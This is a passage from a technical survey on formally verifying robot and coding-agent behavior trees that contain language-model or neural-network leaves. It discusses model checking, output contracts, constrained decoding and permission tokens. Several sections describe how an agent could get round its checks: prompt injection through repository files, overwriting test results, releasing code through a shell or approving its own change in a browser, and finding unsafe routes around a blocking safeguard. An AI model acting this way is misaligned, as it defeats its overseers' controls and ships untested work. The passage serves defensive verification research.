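Libraries and tools also differ in when they clear a memory node's record of which children have finished. Suppose a sequence with memory has finished a battery check and is running a flight when its parallel parent succeeds because of another child. PyTrees erases the sequence's record whenever a node above it finishes, so the next run begins with the battery check. The models that BTCompiler generates appear to keep the record, so the next run resumes the flight and skips the check. Ingrand notes that implementations also differ after the root succeeds, with some continuing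 to tick the tree and others stopping.

The same formula can also mean different things in different tools. In *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*, Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues (2024) tested BehaVerify and MoVe4BT on a tree that raises a counter to a target value and leaves it there. They wanted to prove F G (the check succeeds), where the check compares the counter with its target. One step in BehaVerify is a whole tick, so the formula means that the check succeeds on every tick from some point onward, which is true. MoVe4BT takes several steps within a tick, and the check is not active in all of them, so the formula is false there. For the comparison, they had to use the weaker formula F (the check succeeds), which doesn't require the counter to stay at its target.

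One defense is to run the same tree in several independent forms and compare the results. BehaVerify generates a Haskell program that directly follows the formal definition of a tick, and its developers compare that program with both the Python version and the nuXmv model. This can expose translation errors, but it does not help an engineer whose robot uses a library with different rules.

A language-model leaf does not change these rules, but it makes the differences matter more. Several of the differences concern what happens after a node returns Running, and a leaf that waits for a language model returns Running for much longer than a simple condition or a quick calculation does.

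### The leaf's code differs from its model

*Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) describes an action in a typical library as a class that the user writes in Python or C++. The first version of BehaVerify could model some standard leaves automatically. For a custom leaf, it produced a template, and the user filled in the behavior by hand in the model checker's language. It recognized a custom leaf's blackboard variables only if the programmer had listed them in a special field, so forgetting an entry could leave a variable out of the model. In 2024, Serbinowska and colleagues replaced this process by having the user describe each leaf in BehaVerify's own language. The user can still describe a leaf incorrectly, especially one that calls existing robot software.

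Biggar and Shames show how easily this happens with a textbook tree in which a robot opens a door, passes through it and closes it. The three actions are children of a sequence without memory. Readers usually assume that OpenDoor returns Success immediately if the door is already open. An engineer who models the leaf that way can prove that the robot gets through the door, provided the door stays open and the robot keeps moving.

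Real code for OpenDoor might need several ticks to move the robot and look at the door before it can report a result. The first time OpenDoor succeeds, PassThrough starts and returns Running. On the next tick, the sequence goes back to OpenDoor, which starts looking at the door again and returns Running, so PassThrough has to stop. When OpenDoor succeeds again, PassThrough runs for one more tick before it has to stop again. The robot never gets through because its code takes several ticks to check whether the door is open, while the model assumes the result is available immediately. Biggar and Shames call this the progress problem and point out that it can affect any action that follows another action in a sequence without memory.

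The gap is wider for a language-model leaf because engineers can't read code to find out what the leaf will do. An engineer might model EditCode as changing only source files. If the language model can run shell commands, it could also overwrite the file where RunTests stores its result, and a proof that relied on that assumption would no longer apply.

### The world changes during a tick

A video game updates its world in discrete steps and can split every action into pieces that each fit in one step. Biggar and Shames argue that this often makes no sense in robotics, where an action such as a drone's Hover has no natural pieces. Robot libraries therefore let an action continue in the background while later ticks check its status. Verification tools such as BehaVerify still treat a tick as instantaneous and let the environment change only between ticks.

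A verification result can depend on how fast the environment is assumed to change. Serbinowska and colleagues modeled a drone with limited vision that searches a grid for a moving target. The drone always finds the target eventually if the target can move once every 10 turns, but if it can move every 5 turns, the checker returns a counterexample in which the target circles a tree that blocks the drone's view and stays out of sight forever. A proof for the slower target would no longer apply if each tick took twice as long in real time, because the target would then move twice as often per tick. A leaf that makes the whole behavior tree wait for a language model can easily slow ticks by that much.

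If the action runs in the background instead, the tree has to be able to stop it. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) assumes that an action can halt quickly enough for the tree to respond within the same tick. But on a physical robot, stopping safely can itself be an action. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a two-legged robot that must put both feet on the ground before it stops walking. In Ingrand's drone experiments a tick lasted 100 milliseconds, and a walking robot might need longer than that to finish a step. Until it does, the old action and its replacement may both be controlling the robot, and a model that assumes instant halting does not include this overlap.

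A similar question arises when a parallel node succeeds while some of its children are still running. Ingrand added two settings to resolve it, one that makes the node halt those children and one that makes it wait for them. If neither is on, the children's actions can continue after the node reports its result.

Actions that run at the same time can also interfere through the blackboard, causing a race, in which the outcome depends on which operation happens first. For example, a condition might read a value just before a background action changes it, so that the tree acts on outdated information. *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) reports that designers rarely run behaviors in parallel because of such problems, and that those who do keep the behaviors simple or make sure in advance that they cannot conflict. The related work section of *Behavior Trees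 with Dataflow* (2024) mentions programming models that prevent races on shared data, including the language Rust. A leaf written in such a language can still race with an outside program, such as a service that edits the same files.

A language-model leaf makes all these assumptions harder to meet. A five-second call spans 50 ticks at the rate of Ingrand's drone, and the reply is based on a description of the world that is five seconds old. Canceling the call does not undo a file edit or a message that the agent has already sent. Suppose the coding agent's tests have passed, the reviewer has not yet approved, and the tree is running EditCode. Once approval arrives, the next tick goes to Deploy, and EditCode should stop. If EditCode is running in the background and does not stop at once, it may still be changing files while Deploy releases them.

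### The checker runs out of time

Like BehaVerify's naive encoding and BT2Fiacre, MoVe4BT and BT2BIP have exceeded time limits. Serbinowska and colleagues stopped MoVe4BT after more than a minute without a result, both on a tree with 250 nodes and on a robot in a 22-by-22 grid. They also report that BT2BIP timed out on LTL requirements for larger trees. Whether a tool times out depends on the machine and on how long the user is willing to wait. Ingrand completed the drone's height check in BT2Fiacre on a computer with 256 GB of memory, whereas Serbinowska and colleagues used one with 16 GB.

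In 2022, Serbinowska and colleagues tested how the ranges of a tree's variables affect verification time. They checked three versions of an underwater vehicle's controller, which had the same tree and differed only in how many values each blackboard variable could take. With one of their early encodings, checking two requirements about obstacle warnings took 0.54 seconds in the smallest version and 323 seconds in the largest. With their best encoding at the time, the same checks took 0.17 and 1.10 seconds. A better encoding can therefore considerably raise the size at which verification becomes impractical, but an engineer may not know beforehand whether a particular model is small enough. Ingrand found it hard to predict the number of reachable states from a tree, because a large tree can have few of them and a small one with loops and parallel nodes can have too many to handle.

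Serbinowska and colleagues proved in 2024 that a behavior tree can simulate any Turing machine if its blackboard can hold unbounded integers. One unbounded integer stores the contents of the machine's tape, another stores the position on the tape, and a bounded integer stores the machine's internal state. Each of the machine's rules becomes a subtree of three nodes. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will halt, so no checker, whatever its encoding, can settle every requirement for these trees. If every variable has finitely many values, a checker can in principle always reach a verdict, though it may take far too long.

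Language-model agents are hard to fit into a finite model because their record of earlier messages and observations grows with every call. An engineer has to decide which facts in that record matter and represent them with a few variables. In systems with several agents, the states also multiply, so Ingrand expects that a model of several trees running together would probably be too large to check. Ten agents with only 1,000 states each could have up to 10³⁰ combinations.

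Engineers who reach this limit can simplify the model, drop some requirements or rely on runtime monitors, which can check only the run in progress. A simplified model may leave out the behavior that causes a fault, and Ingrand warns that it would no longer exactly match the program that runs on the robot. The drone's battery fault shows that dropping requirements is just as risky.

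## What can be proved when the language model may output anything

An engineer can prove things about a tree without predicting what its language model will write. The proof requires a complete list of what the leaf that calls the model may do, and a way to prevent it from doing anything else. The engineer models the leaf as a nondeterministic choice from that list, as BehaVerify does with the wandering drone's next move, and the checker tries every option on every tick. If no combination of options violates the requirement, the requirement holds however poor the language model is, even if it follows an attacker's instructions.

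Researchers who verify language-model agents outside robotics use the same idea. *AgentVerify* (2026) treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine that the surrounding code defines. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, assumes that the language model is adversarial and can affect the world only through a typed tool-calling interface.

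### Why the proof carries over

A trace records which basic facts are true at each step of a run, such as "Deploy acts" or "the current version has passed the tests". The argument depends on one relation between the traces that the real agent can produce and those of its model:

Traces(agent) ⊆ Traces(model)

According to a theorem in RWTH Aachen's lecture slides, this inclusion holds exactly when every linear-time property of the model is also a property of the agent. A linear-time property is any requirement on individual runs, so every LTL formula expresses one. Proofs use the direction from inclusion to properties. If every trace of the model satisfies a formula, and the agent's traces are all among them, then every trace of the agent satisfies it too.

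The inclusion follows by induction on ticks. The agent and the model start in the same state. Suppose they still match after some number of ticks. In the next tick, the inner nodes follow the same rules in both, the fixed leaves and the environment do something that their models permit, and the language-model leaf does something that its contract allows. The model has a transition for each of these, so one transition leads to the state that the agent has just entered. The two therefore match after this tick too, and so for the whole run.

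In the formal definition by Serbinowska and colleagues, a tree's transition function returns a set of possible next states, and a trace is any sequence in which each state belongs to the set returned for the state before it. The definition doesn't restrict how the next state is chosen from that set, so the choice can depend on the prompt, the sampling temperature, earlier messages or a malicious web page. These inputs make a language-model leaf hard to specify, but the proof requires only a list of the leaf's possible results.

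Replacing the language model with a newer one requires no new proof, as long as the same code enforces the same contract. The swap test of Biggar and colleagues would require the new language model to match the old one's return values, but this proof does not, because the model of the leaf allows every status in every state. However, fewer requirements pass, since each extra behavior allowed is another way a requirement could be violated. Some counterexamples will show behavior that the real language model would never produce.

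Listing outcomes instead of texts also makes the search much smaller. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of twenty tokens, but the surrounding code may reduce them all to a handful of outcomes. Metere considers an agent with ten permitted capabilities and one further outcome for any call outside them. Eight calls then have 11⁸ possible sequences, about 214 million, which a computer can search exhaustively. That search covers only eight calls, whereas a model checker for a finite-state tree covers runs of any length because it searches states instead of sequences.

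The theorem assumes that every run is infinite. If the tree waits for a language model call that never returns, the ticks stop and the run ends. A safety proof still holds, because everything the agent did before it stalled is also the beginning of some run of the formal model, but a liveness proof no longer does, so the contract needs a timeout.

### Claims that some continuation exists

Even with trace inclusion, a CTL formula about what is possible can hold in the model but fail for the agent, because the agent may lack continuations that the model has. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches to an endless line of people. If the model lets each person ask for either kind, it is always possible that the machine will eventually serve ham. But if nobody in the real line likes ham, the machine will never serve it.

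The claim that the drone can always reach its goal has the same weakness. If the language model answers "north" on every tick, the drone stays at the northern wall once it gets there and can't reach a goal anywhere else on the grid. The claim holds in the formal model only because that model also lets the language model choose other directions.

Checking a requirement against every possible environment is called module checking. The original paper, *Module checking*, proves that it is equivalent to ordinary model checking for linear-time requirements. For CTL in general it is much harder, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially, although existing tools need little or no change to handle common forms such as "always possibly". If the language model makes all the free choices, "p stays reachable whichever language model the agent uses" is equivalent to AG AF p, which means that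 every run keeps reaching p. If AG AF p is false, some language model could follow a path that avoids p forever. The AG AF property failed for the drone.

A possibility check can still expose a fault in the tree. If it finds a state from which no continuation reaches deployment, no language model, however capable, can get the agent from that state to deployment.

### The coding agent releases untested code

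The coding agent's tree needs only three true-or-false variables. `passed` is the flag that `RunTests` writes and `TestsPassed?` reads. `approved` records the reviewer's decision, which can change between ticks. `tested` is true if the current version of the program really has passed the tests. The tree cannot read `tested`, which is in the model only so that the requirement can refer to it:

G (Deploy acts → tested)

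EditCode may change the program or leave it alone, and it may return any status. If it changes the program, `tested` becomes false. `RunTests` sets both `passed` and `tested` to the result of the tests. None of the inner nodes has memory. This model violates the requirement in three ticks:

| Tick | Approved | What happens | `passed` afterwards | `tested` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | EditCode changes the program and returns Success. The tests pass. | true | true |
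| 2 | no | `TestsPassed?` succeeds and `Approved?` fails. EditCode changes the program again and returns Running. | true | false |
| 3 | yes | `TestsPassed?` and `Approved?` succeed. `Deploy` releases the program. | true | false |

In the second tick, the sequence stops when `EditCode` returns Running, so the tick never reaches `RunTests` and `passed` keeps its old value. The same thing happens if `EditCode` changes the program and then returns Failure. The language model might introduce an error without malice, for example by tidying the code while the reviewer is reading it. The tree prompts such edits, because every tick without approval goes on to `EditCode`.

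Flags that are never reset also cause faults in ordinary trees. When Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a train-control example from the BT2BIP work, the checker found that the tree violated a requirement that two flags be true only while a variable *v* is zero, because the tree never reset one of the flags.

### The repair, and a proof by hand

The surrounding program can fix the fault by clearing the flag before it starts the language model:

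```
EditCode, on each tick:
    passed = false
    start or continue the language-model call
    return Success, Failure or Running
```

Whenever `passed` is true, `tested` is also true. This holds at the start, when both are false. `EditCode` sets `passed` to false before the program can change, and `RunTests` gives both variables the same value. No other leaf writes to either variable, and the environment changes only `approved`. `Deploy` acts only after `TestsPassed?` has succeeded in the same tick, and the only node between them is `Approved?`, which changes nothing. So `passed` is still true when `Deploy` acts, and therefore `tested` is too. The proof holds whatever edits the language model chooses.

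The order of the first two lines matters on a real system. In the model, a tick is a single step, so clearing the flag after the call would work equally well. But a real call can last for many ticks, and if the flag stayed set during the call, an approval could trigger the release of a half-edited program. Clearing the flag first prevents any tick from reaching `Deploy` while a call is in progress.

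Approval can go out of date in the same way. A reviewer might approve one version, then `EditCode` might produce another that passes the tests, and `Deploy` would release a program no human has read. The requirement allows this because it covers only the tests. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that prevents this problem for build files. A human has to approve a build file, and the runtime stores the approval as a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes the human read. Any edit changes the hash and so invalidates the approval. `Deploy` could apply the same check to both the test result and the approval.

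### Why "eventually deploys" still fails

The agent's owner also wants F (Deploy acts), but the repaired tree does not guarantee it, because the checker allows EditCode to return Running on every tick. A timeout rules that out, but EditCode can still fail every time or keep producing versions that do not pass the tests. Both happen in practice. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) classifies what coding agents do at each turn. Its categories include replies that the surrounding program cannot run and commands that the agent repeats without editing anything in between.

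An engineer can add assumptions until the proof succeeds, but it is easy to choose ones that are too weak. Suppose the tests pass infinitely often and the reviewer's approval is present infinitely often. The agent may still never deploy, because the approval can be absent whenever `passed` is true and return only after EditCode has cleared `passed`. The proof succeeds if the engineer instead assumes that approval eventually arrives and stays. Alternatively, the engineer can replace `Approved?` with an action that returns Running until the reviewer decides, so that the tree doesn't edit a tested version while it waits.

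With either change, the proof still has to assume that EditCode will eventually produce a version that passes. That assumption is about the language model's ability, and nothing in the tree can establish it. Liveness properties remain provable only when ordinary code ensures progress. For example, a timeout ensures that every call to EditCode ends. *AgentVerify* includes a requirement template stating that every request to an external tool receives a response, which is provable if the surrounding code returns an error when the tool does not respond.

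### What the contract has to limit

The safety proof is only as good as the code that keeps EditCode within its contract. The contract has to cover five things:

| What the contract limits | How code outside the model can enforce it | What EditCode could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Offer a fixed set of tools and reject all other calls | Call a release tool directly |
| Form of the reply | Constrain the output, and treat any unusable reply as Failure | Return something that matches no outcome in the model |
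| Writes | Set permissions on files and on the blackboard | Overwrite the stored test result |
| Time | Stop the call and every process it started | Block the tree, or change files after the tests have finished |
| Other routes to the same effect | Withhold network access and credentials | Release the program through a script of its own |

When a call times out, the program has to kill the call's processes as well as stop waiting for them. If it leaves a process running, a second call may succeed and the tests may pass before the old process changes a file. `passed` would then still be true, even though the tests ran on the code before that change.

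### Constraining the output

A menu, like those in Wake and Wagle's system, is the strictest limit on a reply. EditCode has to write code, so a menu is too restrictive for it. Its designer can instead require a structured reply that names one of the permitted files and contains the new text as a string.

Grammar-constrained decoding enforces such a structure while the model generates its reply. Before each token, a checker works out which tokens could still lead to a complete reply that the grammar accepts. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* with a grammar for sums with parentheses. After `1`, the checker allows `+` but blocks `)`, because there is no open parenthesis to close. After `(1`, it allows both.

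The checker is harder to write than this suggests, because tokens do not line up with the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain part of the word `true`, and another may contain two closing brackets. The checker also has to test tens of thousands of tokens at every step without slowing the model down. Bhat and colleagues report that earlier research found several optimized checkers that allowed invalid output or blocked valid output. They used Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, to prove that an algorithm called GreatGramma allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid reply. While proving this, they found and fixed a bug in the published design that could let a reply end partway through a symbol.

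The theorem's most restrictive condition is that whitespace can separate any two symbols without changing the meaning, which may not be true of Python or YAML. A JSON-like format can meet this condition, so a JSON reply with Python code inside a string is a better fit than a grammar for Python itself.

Commercial services offer constrained output too. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that uses constrained decoding to make replies follow a schema, and a strict mode that also validates tool names and inputs. The feature supports only part of JSON Schema, so the surrounding program has to check any limits that part cannot express.

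A perfect mask ensures that the language model can still finish its reply correctly, but a length limit may cut the text off first. The program therefore needs a parser that converts every unusable reply into Failure. This parser is enough for trace inclusion on its own, because it leaves only outcomes that the model of the leaf contains. Constrained decoding reduces the number of wasted calls, but *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that an active output schema can block the tokens an agent needs to call a tool. An agent blocked in this way does no harm but may never finish its task.

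Neither a mask nor a parser checks what the reply means. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a reply can follow its schema and still be false. The coding agent's safety proof still holds in that case because EditCode's contract allows every possible edit, including bad ones. The proof would fail if the language model also reported whether the tests had passed, since a well-formed "yes" could be wrong.

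### Permissions, and other routes to the same effect

Eisenach and colleagues show how a program can enforce limits on writes and other side effects without relying on the model to follow them. When an L3M agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each thing its human owner has permitted, such as writing to certain directories or contacting certain websites. These tokens are unforgeable program values, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model generates. Every function that uses a file, a process or the network requires the matching token. If an agent lacks the token for a tool, the runtime does not offer it that tool.

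The proofs in this section concern what the model can do after an attacker has taken control of it through text it read. For example, a file in a repository might contain a statement that the agent may publish to the main branch. The model may act on this, but the attempt fails because publishing requires an authorization token, which no text can create. A machine-checked proof establishes that file tools reject any path that climbs out of the permitted directories. Links that point outside those directories require a further check at run time.

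The L3M theorems cover individual checks, and Eisenach and colleagues state that they have no safety theorem for a whole session. A behavior-tree proof can fill part of this gap. It assumes limits on single calls and derives a conclusion about entire runs, such as the one about tests and releases.

All of this depends on the checks being impossible to bypass. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that an adversarial language model cannot bring its system into an unsafe state, assuming that a monitor controls every action and that no action has effects beyond those in the formal model. Metere similarly assumes that the runtime can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. An engineer has to examine the whole computer system to justify these assumptions.

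In the coding agent, it is easy to miss that the language model can act through `RunTests`, which executes the program the model has just edited. Even if EditCode has no tool for running commands, it can add lines to the program that overwrite the test result or start a release, and `RunTests` will execute them. The test run should therefore work on a read-only copy, without network access or release credentials, and separate code should record the result. If EditCode may also change the test files, `tested` means only that the program passed whatever tests were left.

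### Why a shell or a browser defeats a short list of actions

A shell, which runs commands typed as text, is a single entry in a list of tools, but it gives the agent everything that the user account can do. A command can start any installed program, including an interpreter for a script that the model has just written. Suppose EditCode has an unrestricted shell under an account that can release software. An accurate contract would then have to allow EditCode to set `passed`, replace the test result and release the program without going through `Deploy`. If the requirement covers every release, the checker finds a violation in a single tick. A browser with a logged-in session is just as broad, since the agent could open the code-review site and approve its own change.

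Blocking dangerous commands by their text is unreliable because many different commands can have the same effect. Even to recognize a file edit, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* has to consider text-replacement commands, redirected output and Python's file functions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it suggests that blocking individual actions can leave a task both unsafe and unfinished.

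Limiting what the shell's process can reach works better than filtering commands. If the operating system lets the process write only to the source directory and gives it no network access or credentials, any command it runs can change only source files. EditCode's contract already allows those changes, so the safety proof still applies. Eisenach and colleagues also distinguish a sandboxed shell, which has no network access, from an unrestricted one, which they exclude from their confinement argument.

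The agent must not have access to the code that enforces these limits. Eisenach and colleagues' file tools reject any path in the directory that holds the agent's permissions, and in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* the model can neither read nor change the monitor.

That code must also be correct. Engineers can verify it, since the machine-checked proofs for GreatGramma and for L3M's permission checks cover executable code. For the coding agent, an engineer would need to state and prove other properties, including that the program clears `passed` before every call and that no process runs past its timeout.

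## Verifying a neural network inside a leaf

A proof that allows a leaf to return any output can't show that the leaf makes progress. The wandering drone may shuttle forever because its model allows any move on any tick. If the model specified the leaf's move in each state, the checker could follow those moves and check whether they reach the goal. An engineer can supply this information for a small neural network.

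*Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) defines a neuro-symbolic behavior tree as one in which at least one leaf uses a neural network to set its status or a blackboard variable. The inner nodes, the requirements and the fastforwarding encoding are unchanged, so BehaVerify checks such a tree like any other.

### From network to table

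BehaVerify's main method treats the network as a black box. The engineer supplies the network as a file and declares its inputs, each of which must be a whole number in a bounded range. BehaVerify then runs the network on every combination of inputs and writes the outputs into the model as a table. For example, one row might list the output "east" for a drone at (3, 4) with a goal at (7, 4). The model checker uses only this table, which involves no approximation, so its verdict is exact for that network.

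Serbinowska and colleagues tested this in 2026 on a drone that flies to one goal after another on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The tree is the same as the wandering drone's, except that a network picks the move. The network's input is the coordinates of the drone and the goal, four numbers that can each take ten values, so the table has 10,000 rows. It outputs one of the four directions or "no move". The researchers trained two networks, each with a single layer of 1,000 neurons. One gave the right answer for all its training data, and the other had an accuracy of 0.9995.

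| Requirement | Accuracy 1.0 | Accuracy 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never enters an obstacle | proved in 0.87 s | proved in 0.95 s |
| The drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle | proved in 9.24 s | refuted in 33.15 s |

For the first network, this establishes the liveness property that failed for the wandering drone. The result requires no assumption about fairness or ability, because the table records what the network does.

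### How a few errors stop the drone forever

An accuracy of 0.9995 means about five wrong answers in 10,000. In the counterexample, the second network keeps choosing an action that makes no progress, and the drone stops permanently before reaching its goal.

Suppose the row for a drone at (3, 4) and a goal at (7, 4) contains "no move". The drone stays where it is and the goal doesn't change, so every later tick looks up the same row and the drone never reaches the goal. A wrong direction can also keep the drone from reaching the goal. If one row sends it east and the row for the next cell sends it back west, it moves between the two cells forever.

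Each wrong row counts once toward accuracy, but a drone in constant use will probably come across one eventually. A trip between two random cells of an empty 10-by-10 grid takes about seven moves. If the errors were spread evenly and each one stopped the drone, it would stop on about 0.35% of trips, or after around 300 trips on average.

The same errors did not break the safety requirement, but only because none of them sent the drone into an obstacle. In the 2025 experiments, Serbinowska and colleagues show an imperfect network that does cause a collision. Obstacle avoidance can be checked one move at a time, but whether the drone reaches its destination depends on how a series of moves combines with the tree and the environment, so testing the network alone can't show whether it will.

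### What limits the table

Verification time with the table depends on the number of possible inputs and hardly at all on the size of the network. In the 2025 experiments, checking the safety requirement on a small grid took about 0.07 seconds whether the network had 100 neurons or 300. On a larger grid with 6.25 million combinations of drone and goal positions, BehaVerify took under 30 seconds to prove that the drone never hits an obstacle. It was still checking whether the drone always reaches its goal when the researchers stopped it after an hour.

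They also modeled part of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses five networks to advise the aircraft how to turn, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. With each network's inputs restricted to 109,989 combinations, building and checking the model took about half a minute. With 456,775 combinations, building it took almost two minutes, and they stopped the unfinished check after ten more minutes. This model has far fewer inputs than the large grid, but they suspect the difficulty arises because it needs five tables that all set the same variable.

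They had to heavily simplify their model of two moving aircraft. It rounds positions and checks the distance between the aircraft every six seconds, so it could miss a collision between checks. They present it as a demonstration, not as evidence that ACAS Xu is safe.

### Reasoning about the network's arithmetic

When there are too many possible inputs to list, BehaVerify has symbolic modes that put the network's calculations into the model. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A neuron therefore follows one of two linear rules, so *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of rules. In 2025, an encoding of this kind took 53 seconds to check the small grid's safety requirement with 100 neurons and 153 seconds with 300, far longer than the table took.

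General model checkers are not designed for a neural network's arithmetic. Serbinowska and colleagues therefore propose first using a specialized verifier to prove facts about the network, such as that it never chooses north when an obstacle lies directly north. The model checker would then use those facts in place of the network.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the leading verifiers start with a range for each input and calculate a range that must contain each output. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next layer adds the two results. A method that tracks only ranges puts each intermediate result between −2 and 2 and their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. Better methods keep each bound as a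 formula in the original inputs, so they can find the narrower range. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem, for example by treating a neuron's two linear rules as separate cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and the bounds and weights must fit in a graphics processor's memory.

These tools now work well on the problems they were built for. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One of the networks had 138 million parameters, although some of the problems for that network allowed only one pixel to change.

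Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and its problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. In a separate benchmark on sentences, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the classifier that takes them as input, which has about 4,000 parameters.

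*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by checking GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model's next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent a given prompt. The method relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed the result in two cases that the method had certified. A factor of 2 removed those errors but reduced the share of certified cases from 54% to 40% at a perturbation size of 0.002. Even a sound certificate of this kind would cover only tiny changes around one prompt, while a proof about a tree must cover the leaf's answer to every prompt it may receive.

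### The table for a language model

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different 1,000-token prompts is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

The drone's table had 10⁴ rows. At a billion model calls per second, an engineer could fill in a table of all two-token prompts in ten seconds, but a table of all four-token prompts would take about 3,200 years. Halving the vocabulary would still leave about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

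Most of those prompts are gibberish that no tree would send. The table needs rows only for prompts that can occur, so a fixed template with a few variable parts makes it much smaller. This doesn't help with EditCode, because its prompt contains source code and test output. Just 300 independent yes-or-no differences in the source files can produce about 10⁹⁰ prompts.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every input in the worst case. They propose approximating the model with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose transitions carry numbers, because standard algorithms can analyze such machines. So far their construction covers only a one-layer transformer, and it starts from a matrix with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With 100,000 tokens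 and a maximum length of two, that matrix would have about 10²⁰ entries.

### Sampling, rounding and updates

Even if the list of prompts were short enough to tabulate, each row of the table holds only one answer, and a model that samples its output can answer the same prompt in several ways. The engineer could list all the possible answers in each row. But unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens, every permitted answer has some chance of appearing, so every row would contain all of them. The table would then be equivalent to the arbitrary leaf of the previous section, but would take much more work.

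Probabilities preserve more information, and *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt meets a requirement. The verifier explores the possible responses as a tree of tokens, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a separate program judges each complete response. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the unacceptable ones 0.03, the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.90 and 0.97. Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so a language model's size does not rule out exact statements about its output. Each pair of bounds applies to only one prompt, so for a wider range of prompts they test a random sample, which gives a statistical estimate instead of a proof. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large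 Language Model Outputs* (2025) similarly checks probabilistic requirements over several steps of text generation.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee one answer per row, because rounding can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. Small networks have a milder form of this problem. Ladner and colleagues warn that a borderline result can change with the order of calculations or the software that runs the network. To make their verdicts reproducible, the organizers fixed the software versions and the processor type. In a neuro-symbolic tree, the network on the robot might therefore give a different output from the one BehaVerify computed for the same row on another machine, and a single wrong row can stop a drone forever.

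An engineer could handle near ties by entering both answers in the row as a nondeterministic choice. A simpler solution is to install the table on the robot instead of the network, but the table may be too large. ACAS Xu's designers introduced neural networks for this reason, to compress a lookup table.

The proof also applies only to the weights that produced the table. The two drone networks had the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but only one passed the liveness check. Retraining therefore requires a new table and a new check, which take about ten seconds for the more accurate drone network. The provider of a hosted language model may change the weights without the engineer's involvement, and editing the prompt template also invalidates the table. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend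 versioning a learned component's specifications and updating them along with the model and its training data.

### A fixed model with a short menu

The table method could still work for a language-model leaf that chooses among a few options on the basis of a few facts. The coding agent might have a leaf that decides whether to edit the code, run the tests, ask the reviewer or stop. Its prompt could be a template with four variable parts:

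| Fact | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | passed, failed, not run | 3 |
| Review | approved, rejected, pending | 3 |
| Edited since the last test | yes, no | 2 |
| Failed attempts, counted up to five | 0 to 5 | 6 |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 108 prompts. An engineer could run the model on all of them and write the highest-scoring option for each into the leaf's description. The checker could then find faults like the drone's, such as a state in which the model keeps asking the reviewer while the tests are failing.

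The table is accurate only if nothing else enters the prompt, including earlier messages and error text. The options must also stay in the same order, since reordering a menu changed many of the choices in Wake and Wagle's tests. The engineer also has to control the weights and the software that runs them, which is easier with a small model on the agent's own computer. Otherwise the model's size matters little, because 108 calls take little compute even for a large model.

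Once the table exists, the tree no longer needs the language model at run time. An engineer can read the 108 rows, correct any that look wrong and install the table as a fixed controller, which would also remove the problems with rounding and updates. EditCode can't be replaced this way because it must respond to code and error messages that nobody has listed in advance.

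## Safety controllers around an unreliable leaf

When a leaf is too complicated to tabulate, an engineer can leave it unverified and surround it with controllers that take over when it gets into trouble or runs out of time. A contract that limits the leaf's actions can establish safety but not progress. Surrounding controllers can establish both, because one of them finishes the task if the unverified leaf doesn't. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, give conditions under which this works. Their tree has three parts:

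```
Sequence (no memory)
├── Fallback
│   ├── Safe?
│   └── EmergencyController
├── Fallback
│   ├── TimeLeft?
│   └── ModelBasedController
└── LearnedController
```

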